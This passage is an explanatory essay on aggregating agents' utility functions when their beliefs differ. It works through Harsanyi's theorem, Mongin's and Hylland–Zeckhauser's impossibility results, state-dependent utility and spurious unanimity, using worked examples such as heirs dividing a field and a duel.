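# Aggregating the utility functions of agents with different beliefs

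## Harsanyi's theorem and its assumption of shared beliefs

In decision theory and welfare economics, aggregating utility functions is the problem of combining the preferences of several agents into those of one. Two heirs who share a field face this problem, as does a government that negotiates for its citizens or an AI system that acts for many users at once. The *members* are the agents whose preferences are combined. The *merged agent*, which economists usually call "society" or "the planner", is the single decision-maker that acts for all of them. Members may want different things and may hold different beliefs about the world, such as how likely a policy is to work.

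Most work on the problem starts from a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi proved that a group that respects its members' unanimous preferences and handles risk as a rational individual would must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem allows members to want different things but assumes that they agree on every probability, and a large later literature is about what happens to the result when they don't.

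### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. An *outcome* describes how things turn out, including everything the members care about. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome. The theory gives each outcome a number, its *utility*, and ranks lotteries by *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

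Utility here represents a person's preferences between gambles, and need not measure pleasure. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to illustrate how utilities are assigned. Someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is given utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is the probability of getting a banana, and otherwise a coconut, that this person would find exactly as good as getting a strawberry for certain. If that probability is one half, the strawberry has utility 0.5. If the person would trade the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, its utility is close to 0.

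John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit such a scheme exactly when they satisfy four axioms. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, if it likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Third, if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both. Fourth, if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.

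Bananas and coconuts were arbitrary endpoints. Choosing others would multiply every utility by a positive constant and then add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An agent's preferences therefore fix its utility function only up to scale and zero point. Changing the endpoints doesn't affect ratios of differences, so it is meaningful to say that the step from coconut to strawberry is twice the step from strawberry to banana. But preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that one person gains more from a strawberry than another does.

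In most decisions nobody supplies the probabilities. The theory then describes the options by *states*, which are the ways the world might be, exactly one of them true. An *act* yields some outcome in each state. Carrying an umbrella is an act that leaves its owner dry in both the rainy and the sunny state; leaving it at home yields a soaking in the rainy one. Each agent has a *subjective probability* for each state, a number that measures how strongly the agent believes in it. If member i gives state s the probability pᵢ(s), and act a yields outcome a(s) there, then the act is worth

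EUᵢ(a) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(a(s))

to that member.

### The theorem

The premise that links the merged agent to its members is the *ex ante Pareto principle*: if every member, judging by their own beliefs and utilities, weakly prefers one act to another (finds it at least as good), then so does the merged agent. "Ex ante" means that the members judge before the outcome is known.

Harsanyi's theorem applies this principle to lotteries. Take a fixed set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Suppose that each of n members ranks the lotteries by the expected value of a utility function uᵢ, that the merged agent ranks the same lotteries by the expected value of a utility function U, and that the ex ante Pareto principle holds. Then there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative, and a constant b, such that for every outcome x

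U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + b.

The number wᵢ is member i's *utility weight*. The constant b makes no difference to any choice.

The strength of the theorem's conclusion depends on the exact form of the Pareto premise. Harsanyi required only that the merged agent be indifferent whenever all members are. This gives the linear formula but allows negative weights, so a merged agent that minimised the sum of everyone's utility would satisfy the premise. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, summarises the stronger variants. The weak-preference version stated above rules out negative weights. If the merged agent must also strictly prefer whatever one member strictly prefers and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive. The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each member there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has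 a preference. Without such a condition, they can be ambiguous. For example, if two members have identical preferences, their combined weight can be inferred from the merged agent's choices, but not how it is divided between them.

Harsanyi also argued for utilitarianism with a thought experiment in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society. That argument has its own theorem, and Mongin (1994) complains that readers confuse the two theorems. Only the theorem about members and a merged agent matters here.

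A small example shows why the formula has to be a sum. Ines and Tomas inherit a field and appoint an agent to decide what to do with it. Their utilities are as follows.

| Use of the field | Ines | Tomas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it fallow | 0 | 0 |
| Vineyard | 10 | 0 |
| Riding stable | 0 | 10 |
| Orchard | 8 | 6 |

An even chance of the orchard or the fallow field is worth 4 to Ines and 3 to Tomas. A lottery with a 40% chance of the vineyard, 30% of the stable and 30% of the fallow field is worth the same to each of them. Both siblings are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the merged agent must be too. If we set its utility for the fallow field at 0, half its utility for the orchard equals 0.4 times its utility for the vineyard plus 0.3 times its utility for the stable. If its utility is 10w₁ for the vineyard and 10w₂ for the stable, then its utility for the orchard is 8w₁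 + 6w₂. The merged agent can choose any utilities for the vineyard and the stable, but those choices determine its utility for the orchard.

Suppose the merged agent ignores this and gives the orchard a bonus for dividing the benefits more evenly. It values the vineyard and the stable at 10 each and the orchard at 20, instead of the 14 that the formula gives with equal weights. It then values the orchard-or-fallow lottery at 10 and the other lottery at 7. If the other lottery improves slightly, to 41% vineyard, 31% stable and 28% fallow, both siblings strictly prefer it, valuing it at 4.1 and 3.1. The merged agent values it at only 7.2 and still picks the orchard-or-fallow lottery.

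*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's combined and considered wishes. The post argues that equality is valuable because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already include this aversion. A designer who adds a further term for equality therefore risks building an AI that sometimes does what every person alive would reject.

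### The geometry of the proof

We can plot Ines's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Tomas's on the vertical axis. The four uses of the field are the points (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 6). A lottery between two uses lies on the line that joins them, so the lotteries together fill the four-sided figure with these corners. The figure is *convex*, which means the line between any two of its points stays inside it.

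Both siblings are indifferent between two lotteries at the same point, so the merged agent is too. Its utility therefore depends only on a lottery's position in the figure. Since the merged agent also maximises expected utility, a point halfway between two others has the average of their utilities. Plotted as height above the figure, its utility therefore forms a flat surface, like a tilted roof, whose height is w₁ times the horizontal coordinate plus w₂ times the vertical one plus a constant. By the Pareto principle, the surface never falls as we move right or up, so neither weight is negative.

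Points that give the merged agent equal utility lie on straight, parallel lines. The highest-utility line that still touches the figure is called a supporting line, and it touches the figure at the merged agent's best option. Its slope gives the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, the best option is the orchard. The orchard stays best as long as Ines's weight is between half and three times Tomas's. Above that range the vineyard is best, and below it the stable is.

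Harsanyi's original proof relied on an unstated assumption that any fate for one member can occur together with any fate for another. Later proofs don't need it. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) uses a separating hyperplane, which is similar to the supporting line but in more dimensions. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) treats each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. Suppose the merged agent's vector had a nonzero component at right angles to every member's vector and to the constant vector. Shifting a little probability between outcomes in that direction would then change the merged agent's expected utility but no member's, which contradicts the Pareto premise. So the merged agent's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and a constant.

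The proof is so short that some readers suspect it. *Harsanyi's trick*, a blog post, applies the same argument to holidays that differ in remoteness and duration. It assumes that the remoteness of a lottery between two holidays is their average remoteness, and likewise for duration. If lotteries are evaluated by expectation, a holiday's value must then be remoteness plus duration. That is absurd, since remoteness could equally be measured as the logarithm of the distance in kilometres. The post attributes the result to premises that look harmless but together require the value of an average to equal the average of the values.

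The diagnosis is right about holidays, since a traveller need not be indifferent between two lotteries just because their average distances match. The case of Ines and Tomas is different, because the utility of a lottery to Ines reflects how she actually ranks lotteries, not a stipulation. The Pareto principle is a substantive requirement to defer to that ranking when Tomas agrees. Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject either the Pareto principle for lotteries or the requirement that the merged agent maximise expected utility.

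A reader of the CEV post challenged the requirement that the merged agent maximise expected utility. In the reader's example, one agent cares only that most of the universe become paperclips, and another cares only that most of it become staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. To leave neither worse off than fighting would, a merged agent would have to prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to the certainty of either. No expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. Another participant replied that the two could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary merged agent. The critic thought this missed the point, because the coin would then determine the outcome that the merged agent's preferences were supposed to determine.

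### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not fix the size of the weights. Tomas's preferences stay the same if he multiplies all his utilities by ten, giving the stable 100 and the orchard 60. A merged agent that simply adds the siblings' utilities chose the orchard before, with 14 against 10 for the vineyard and 10 for the stable. Now it gets 10 for the vineyard, 100 for the stable and 68 for the orchard, so it builds the stable. To keep choosing as before, it would have to divide Tomas's weight by ten. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities it multiplies, and "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to set the scales.

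Some presentations state the theorem with an unweighted sum, with each member's utility scaled to include the weight. In either form, the merged agent acts as if it had an exchange rate between Ines's utility and Tomas's. One convention sets each member's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but choosing it is a judgement about fairness that the theorem neither supports nor excludes.

There is also a dispute over whether the sum has any moral meaning. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. John Weymark added that other numbers represent the same preferences equally well but would make the formula nonlinear. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply with a proof that assumes an observer who already ranks sure outcomes by the sum of people's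 welfare, and whose ranking extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's own conditions. Given some technical conditions, the observer's welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of them. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory offered one. The dispute matters little for a merged agent whose job is to serve its members' preferences, because the theorem restricts the agent's choices whatever the sum measures.

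### Where shared beliefs enter

Ines valued the 40–30–30 lottery at 4 and Tomas valued it at 3, but in all these calculations they and the merged agent used the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's use of lotteries presupposes this agreement, so the members of his group can differ in taste but not in belief. That assumption is harmless for a roulette wheel. In politics, however, they observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, and much of the disagreement is about how to achieve them.

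Studying such disagreements requires the framework that Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage's agents choose between acts whose outcomes have no given probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they reveal both a utility function over outcomes and a personal probability distribution over states. The merged agent, like each member, therefore needs both.

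In the field example, suppose that the mayor is up for re-election and neither sibling cares who wins. Ines gives the mayor a 90% chance and Tomas gives her 30%. Someone proposes the act "vineyard if she wins, stable if she loses". Ines expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from it, and Tomas expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. The point (9, 7) lies outside the four-sided figure, so no lottery with agreed chances could give them both such high expected utilities. If the siblings shared a probability p for the mayor's victory, the act would be at (10p, 10 − 10p), on the straight line between the vineyard and the stable. With their actual beliefs, both prefer it to the orchard, which gives them 8 and 6. The flat-roof argument doesn't apply to this act, because its place on the plot comes from two different probabilities and the merged agent has to evaluate it with just one.

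Even when members have different beliefs, they can agree on the chance of every outcome of some acts. Gilboa and his co-authors call only these acts lotteries. There are many lotteries if every event that a member thinks possible can be divided into less likely ones. A theorem of Lyapunov then guarantees that, for any list of chances, the states can be partitioned into events to which all members assign exactly those chances, however much they disagree about other events. Harsanyi's argument applies unchanged to lotteries, so the merged agent's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities.

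In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined both kinds of uncertainty in a model where an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances. For example, the winner of a horse race might determine which roulette wheel the agent gets to spin. Agents agree on each wheel's chances but may disagree about which horse will win. An act's expected utility is found by averaging utility first over each wheel's objective chances, then over the agent's subjective probabilities for the horses. An act that offers the same wheel whichever horse wins is an ordinary lottery, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to such acts. The theorem again determines the form of the merged agent's utility function, but not what the merged agent should believe about the horses.

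In the discussion under the CEV post, one participant doubted that any of this matters for an advanced AI, because the AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone and the Pareto principle could refer to what people would want if they knew as much as it did. Another participant answered that this depends on what prior probabilities really are and on whether people share them. The first participant's proposal also replaces the Pareto principle with a different one. Ines and Tomas agree on the election act given their own beliefs, and a merged agent that first corrects those beliefs no longer defers to their agreement. This may be justified. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference.

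But a merged agent that maximises expected utility has to put a number on the mayor's chances. Which number should it use, and would any number let it follow Ines and Tomas whenever they agree about an act?

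## Why one belief and one utility function cannot respect every unanimous preference

Suppose the merged agent weights the siblings equally and gives the mayor a probability p of winning. It then values the act "vineyard if she wins, stable if she loses" at 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, and the orchard at 14. So it plants the orchard whatever p is, although Ines and Tomas both prefer to let the election decide.

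Unequal weights fix one conflict with the agents' preferences but create another. If Ines's weight is 4, Tomas's is 1 and p is 0.95, the merged agent chooses the election act, by 38.5 to 38. But it also prefers "vineyard if the mayor wins, fallow if she loses" to a lottery with a 92% chance of the vineyard and an 8% chance of the fallow field. Ines prefers the lottery because she gives the mayor only a 90% chance of winning, and Tomas is indifferent because he gets nothing either way.

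These failures are instances of an impossibility theorem. Suppose the members differ sufficiently in both beliefs and utilities, and the merged agent maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution and a *state-independent utility*, which values an outcome the same in every state. Then the merged agent can satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle only by giving some members a utility weight of zero. If no two members hold the same beliefs, only one member, called a dictator in social choice theory, keeps any weight, and the merged agent copies that member's beliefs and tastes.

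### A proof with two prizes

Ann thinks that a state R, say rain tomorrow, has probability 0.9, and Bob thinks it has probability 0.1. One prize is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Getting nothing is worth 0 to both. Everyone agrees on a roulette wheel's chances.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to lotteries on the wheel, so the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. The merged agent values Ann's prize at w_A and Bob's prize at w_B, and it assigns probability q to R.

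Now compare two options: "Ann's prize if R, otherwise nothing", and a spin of the wheel that gives Ann her prize with chance 0.9. Ann values both at 0.9. Bob values both at 0. Since both members are indifferent, the merged agent must be indifferent too. It values the first option at w_A · q and the second at w_A · 0.9, so

w_A · (q − 0.9) = 0.

The same comparison with Bob's prize and a chance of 0.1 gives

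w_B · (q − 0.1) = 0.

q is 0.9 if Ann has positive weight and 0.1 if Bob does. It cannot be both, so one of them has zero weight. They can't both have zero weight, because the merged agent would then be indifferent between all acts.

With more members, the same argument applies to each one separately. If every member has a private prize, then every member with positive weight must agree exactly with the merged agent about the probability of every event. This holds however small the disagreement is. If Ann gave an event probability 0.51 and Bob gave it 0.50, they could not both have positive weight.

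The theorem is less severe than it sounds, because it applies to any violation, however small. Suppose the merged agent gives those two beliefs equal weight and assigns a probability of 0.505. It violates the Pareto principle, but it can go against a preference that Ann and Bob share only when at least one of them expects to gain no more than a hundredth of a prize. The violations get larger as the two beliefs move further apart.

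### The published theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied general procedures for turning members' beliefs and utilities into group decisions. They assumed that the group's belief depends only on members' beliefs and its values only on members' values, that the group adopts any belief all members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs meets these conditions.

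Letting the group's belief depend on what the members want, as well as on what they think, does not avoid the problem. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) assumed no aggregation procedure. He took one fixed collection of preferences and looked for any group preference that fits it. He worked in Savage's framework, which has no lotteries with known probabilities, and relied instead on Savage's assumption that events can always be divided further. Under the weaker Pareto conditions, and given enough diversity among the members, he found that only dictatorial solutions exist.

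He found no solution under the strong Pareto condition, which requires the merged agent to share any member's strict preference that no other member opposes. Even dictatorship fails this condition. If Ann dictates, the merged agent is indifferent between Bob's prize and nothing, although Bob wants the prize and Ann has no objection.

Three years later, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin moved the problem to the Anscombe–Aumann framework of horse races and roulette wheels, which the proof above also uses. In his example, an insurer considering a new policy consults a panel of experts. He doesn't know how to elicit probabilities, so he asks them to rank the possible versions of the policy and tries to build his own ranking from theirs.

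In this setting, differences in taste and differences in belief each restrict the insurer separately. If no expert's utility function is a combination of the others' and a constant, the insurer must copy one expert's probabilities. If no expert's probability distribution is a combination of the others', he must copy one expert's utilities (or, if the Pareto principle covers only indifference, possibly their exact reverse). With two experts, both conditions hold if their probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other.

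*Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2006) traces the conflict to two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, which keep tastes separate from beliefs. Each is incompatible with the strong Pareto condition. P3 requires that an agent who prefers one sure outcome to another still prefers it given that some event occurs. P4 requires that an agent's choice of which event to stake a prize on doesn't depend on what the prize is.

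### Giving up a premise

The most popular response is to give up part of the Pareto principle. The merged agent can then hold any belief and keep everyone's weight positive. It might give rain a probability of 0.5 and value "Ann's prize if R" at half of Ann's prize, even though Ann thinks the act is worth more. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, calls this the "Savage approach" because it preserves Savage's axioms for the group. Gilboa and colleagues, for example, keep the principle only for acts whose probabilities the members agree on. Sprumont's "Pareto approach" keeps the whole principle and changes the group's preferences instead.

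One such change is to let the merged agent leave some acts unranked. It could hold a set of probabilities and prefer one act to another only when the preference holds under every probability in the set. This fails for Ann and Bob because, with both 0.9 and 0.1 in its set, the merged agent cannot rank "Ann's prize if R" against an even chance of Ann's prize. The Pareto principle requires a ranking, since Ann prefers the first and Bob is indifferent. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that a merged agent with incomplete preferences must still ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that all members consider most plausible. This holds even when the members themselves find some probabilities more plausible than others.

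The impossibility also holds under a version of the Pareto principle designed for members who withhold judgement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) replaces the usual principle with the rule that if no member finds X at least as good as Y, the merged agent must not find X at least as good as Y either. When members can compare every pair of options, this rule is the usual Pareto principle for strict preferences, because a member who doesn't find X at least as good as Y must prefer Y.

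Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two others in equal proportion doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers. The proof uses this axiom to show that a 0.9 chance of a prize is worth 0.9 times as much to the merged agent as the prize itself. Weakening the axiom slightly does little to solve the problem. Nakamura reports that Stéphane Zuber imposed a much weaker version on the group in 2016 and still found it difficult to respect everyone's preferences.

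Economists have designed models for *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty that an agent cannot sum up in a single probability distribution. Replacing expected utility with one of these models for everyone does not help either. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) reviews attempts to do this. It reports that the ex ante Pareto principle then generally requires all agents to have the same beliefs and the same attitude to ambiguity, and in fact to be expected-utility maximisers. If everyone judges an act by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, the principle leads to dictatorship even when everyone's beliefs are the same.

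Dropping independence altogether for the merged agent makes it possible to respect every unanimous preference. Sprumont sets the utility of each member's worst outcome at 0 and multiplies the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs. The exponents in this product can differ between members and can depend on the beliefs. An act that every member prefers always has a higher product. With equal exponents, "Ann's prize if R, Bob's prize otherwise" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a fair coin toss between the two prizes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

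Sprumont argues for the product because, unlike a sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, it doesn't depend on anyone's best outcome. He describes two patients with different diseases, each of whom cares only about the treatment for their own. Each disease may have no treatment, a good one or an excellent one. If we set each patient's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 and add, then a good treatment for disease A alone ties with a good treatment for disease B alone, at ½ each. If researchers then discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, the good treatment becomes the second patient's best outcome. Its utility rises to 1, which breaks the tie in that patient's favour. The discovery doesn't affect the product. Sprumont proves that only products of this kind satisfy a continuity condition and the Pareto principle for strict preferences and are also unaffected by additions to the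 menu that every member finds at least as good as their old worst outcome.

But the product is zero whenever one member is sure of their worst outcome, so it ranks an excellent treatment for A and none for B as equal to no treatment for anybody. It also ranks the coin toss between Ann's and Bob's prizes above either prize for certain. The critic of the CEV post wanted a merged agent that could prefer such a coin toss between paperclips and staples. Anyone who finds that preference irrational will want to keep independence.

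The premise about diversity of tastes is different, because nobody chooses how diverse a group is. If all members have the same utility function u, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

Σₛ (Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s)) · u(a(s)).

If the weights add up to 1, the bracketed expression is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The merged agent can use that average as its belief, a method called *linear pooling*, and satisfy the Pareto principle while giving every member a positive weight. For example, the theorem doesn't rule out merging the preferences of doctors who disagree about the diagnosis but all want the patient to recover.

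Partial overlap in tastes can also be enough. Mongin notes that compromises may exist when some utility functions are combinations of others. For example, suppose two members of a group of four want only Ann's prize, and give R probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The other two want only Bob's prize, and give R probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Each pair's average is 0.6. A merged agent that weights all four members equally and gives R a probability of 0.6 values "Ann's prize if R" at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is the sum of the members' own values for it, 0.9 and 0.3. The merged agent's value equals the sum of the members' values for every other act too, so it respects every unanimous preference, even though all four members have different beliefs.

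The example works because the two camps have the same average belief. In a large population where people's tastes were unrelated to their forecasts, the camps' average beliefs would roughly match, and a merged agent that used the whole population's average belief would come close to satisfying the Pareto principle. The theorem matters more where people who want the same things also expect the same things, as the supporters of a political party often do.

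### Utility that depends on the state

The remaining premise is that the merged agent values an outcome the same in every state. This is often false for individuals. In Mongin's standard example, a person may live or die, and money is usually worth less to them if they die. So there is reason to drop the premise even apart from the problem of aggregating preferences.

Without it, the merged agent can simply add up what each act is worth to each member, by that member's own beliefs:

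W(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(a(s)).

This objective satisfies the Pareto principle because if every member finds a at least as good as b, each inner sum is at least as large for a as for b, and so is the total. With equal weights, the election act scores 9 + 7 = 16 and the orchard scores 14, so the objective ranks the election act higher, as Ines and Tomas both do.

W is also an expected utility, in a loose sense. Choose any probability distribution q that gives every state a positive probability, and define the merged agent's utility for outcome x in state s as

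v(s, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(x) / q(s).

Then W(a) = Σₛ q(s) · v(s, a(s)). The q(s) multiplying v cancels the q(s) in the denominator of v, so the equation holds for any q. If Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1, three choices of q give the following utilities.

| Probability of R | Ann's prize in R | Bob's prize in R | Ann's prize if not R | Bob's prize if not R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
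| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |

The agents in the three rows make the same choice in every situation, although one is unsure about rain, one expects it and one doesn't. This is because multiplying each utility by the probability of its state gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in every row. So nobody could work out from the merged agent's choices how likely it thinks rain is.

Individuals face a milder version of this problem. As Mongin points out, anyone's choices fit many pairs of probabilities and state-dependent utilities. The usual remedy is to pick the one probability distribution that makes utility state-independent. No such distribution exists for the merged agent, because it values Ann's prize nine times as highly as Bob's in R and a ninth as highly otherwise. Changing q rescales both utilities within a state by the same factor, so it does not change their ratio.

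The same ratios show how W violates Savage's axioms P3 and P4. The merged agent is indifferent between the two prizes when it must award one for certain, but prefers to award Ann's if R occurs, which violates P3. It prefers to bet on R when the prize is Ann's, but against R when the prize is Bob's, which violates P4. Chambers and Hayashi also prove that if a merged agent maximises a state-dependent expected utility and is indifferent whenever all members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, like W. Mongin proves the matching result for horse races and roulette wheels.

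More information might reveal the merged agent's belief. Mongin tries a method that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983, in which an agent ranks acts twice, first using its own beliefs and then as it would if its probabilities were some stated distribution q. Since q is known, the second ranking reveals the agent's utilities in each state. Those utilities and the first ranking together reveal its actual probabilities.

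If the merged agent must satisfy the Pareto principle in both rankings, the paradox comes back. Suppose every member uses the same q in the second ranking. The merged agent's utility in state s is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities there, with some weights bᵢ. In the first ranking, its probability p₀(s) times its utility is a weighted sum of each member's probability times utility, with weights aᵢ. Combining the two gives

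bᵢ · p₀(s) = aᵢ · pᵢ(s)

for every member i, in every state where each member has a private prize. Over those states, the merged agent's relative probabilities are therefore those of any member who has weight in both rankings. Once the merged agent has an identifiable belief there, the belief is a copy of somebody's.

This conclusion is weaker than the original theorem because it covers only states in which tastes are diverse. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers who care about their activities only in good weather, when one cares whether they climb or canoe and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. The merged agent must adopt one holidaymaker's beliefs about the relative chances of different kinds of good weather, but the argument places no such restriction on its beliefs about bad weather. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) similarly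 finds that, for two members whose state-dependent utilities can be identified, a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility weakens the paradox but does not remove it. He also doubts the method itself, because an agent may be unable to make sense of what it would prefer if it had different probabilities. This doubt seems even stronger for a merged agent, whose beliefs have yet to be determined.

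### Whether a group can do without a belief

A merged agent that maximises W is consistent in most of the ways that matter for choice. It can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence. No sequence of trades, each of which it prefers, can return it to its original position with less money.

A bookmaker could still profit from the merged agent. Suppose Ann and Bob value money in proportion to its amount. The bookmaker offers Ann a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and Bob a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, for 0.8 each. Each is 90% sure of winning and expects to gain 0.1, so the merged agent accepts both offers. The bookmaker collects 1.6 and pays out 1, so Ann and Bob together lose 0.6 whether or not it rains. The bookmaker's profit depends on the merged agent being able only to accept or reject the offers. If it can also move money between Ann and Bob,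 it does better to have them bet against each other, and then it never accepts a sure loss to an outsider.

A more basic complaint is that the merged agent has no determinate probability for rain. Mongin rejects the approach on this ground, because he thinks a theory that leaves subjective probability indeterminate has given up what made it Bayesian, so that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Pivato and Tchouante give a related reason to keep beliefs separate. They regard what a group should believe as an epistemic problem and how it should weigh its members' welfare as an ethical one, and they see no reason why one theorem should settle both. The two can't be recovered separately from W, because a member's probability and utility weight enter only as a product. Doubling Ann's weight has the same effect as doubling her probability for every state.

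One reply is that the probabilities in Savage's theory need not be beliefs. Sprumont describes them as an abstract system of weights, which may reflect more than how likely a person thinks each event is. He cites an example from an exchange between Savage and Aumann about a man whose wife is gravely ill. The man may think she will very likely die, but put little weight on that event in his choices because he would not enjoy life without her. An observer who assumed that his utilities were state-independent would conclude that he was optimistic about her survival. If members' probabilities are weights of this kind, a merged agent may have no factual error to correct, and Sprumont thinks it is then dangerous to override a unanimous preference.

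W can include this man's preferences without separating his fear from his forecast, because it depends only on how much he values each act overall, on a scale comparable with the other members'. Constructing a merged agent that pools beliefs requires that separation for every member. Mongin grants that working with members' overall preferences has a definite advantage here, since an insurer who knows nothing about eliciting probabilities can still ask his experts for rankings.

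So the answer depends on what the merged agent is for. Ines and Tomas appointed an agent to manage a field for them. If it picks the act they both want, they have little reason to mind that it has no probability for the election result, and they could ask a pollster for one. They may mind later that following the same formula over time favours whichever of them expected what happened. But that complaint is about fairness between them, and the agent could not answer it any better if it had a probability.

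The insurer, by contrast, will bear the losses himself, and he consulted the experts to find out how likely those losses are. A ranking that gives floods more weight because the expert who fears them also has strong tastes is no use to him. Mongin's preferred solution, which Mongin qualifies heavily, is for the insurer to learn to elicit probabilities after all, and then to build one summary of the experts' beliefs and another of their utilities. That puts the insurer back in Hylland and Zeckhauser's setting. Unless he copies one expert's beliefs, he must be prepared to reject a policy that every expert ranks above the one he sells.

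## When unanimous agreement rests on opposite beliefs

An adviser may have a good reason to reject a plan that all his clients prefer if they prefer it only because they disagree about what it will do. Mongin (2015) calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. The clients differ in both beliefs and tastes, but these differences offset each other, so the clients rank two acts the same way for opposite reasons. Since then, economists have proposed several rules for deciding which unanimous preferences a merged agent may ignore.

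### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each man assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which means death. A man who expects to win with probability p values the duel at p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he wants to fight only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

Suppose each man puts his own chance of winning at 90% and therefore values the duel at 0.4. Both want to fight, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires the merged agent to prefer the duel too. But each man would value the duel very differently if he held his opponent's belief.

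| | First man wins with probability 0.9 (his own belief) | First man wins with probability 0.1 (his opponent's belief) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the first man | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Value to the second man | −4.4 | 0.4 |

The Pareto principle depends only on the two positive numbers. If the men held the same belief, whatever it was, at least one of them would back down. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, so their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

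Such cases are common. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework they arise whenever two members hold different beliefs, even slightly different ones, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 30% and another gives it 20%. The event is then enlarged to include part of the remaining possibilities, a part that both members consider to hold a third of the remaining probability. The first member gives the larger event a probability of 53%, and the second gives it 47%. Both therefore prefer an act that yields the first member's favourite outcome if the larger event occurs, and the second member's favourite if it doesn't, over an act that does the reverse.

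### Mongin's argument against deferring

Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between L, a poor and traditional country, and its neighbour T, which is modernising fast. Some citizens of L think the bridge will let in people, products and techniques from T and end a way of life that they consider backward. The others love that way of life and think L is too small to interest businessmen from T, so they expect the bridge only to make life slightly more convenient. Everyone in L wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it as soon as they agree. Mongin claims that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

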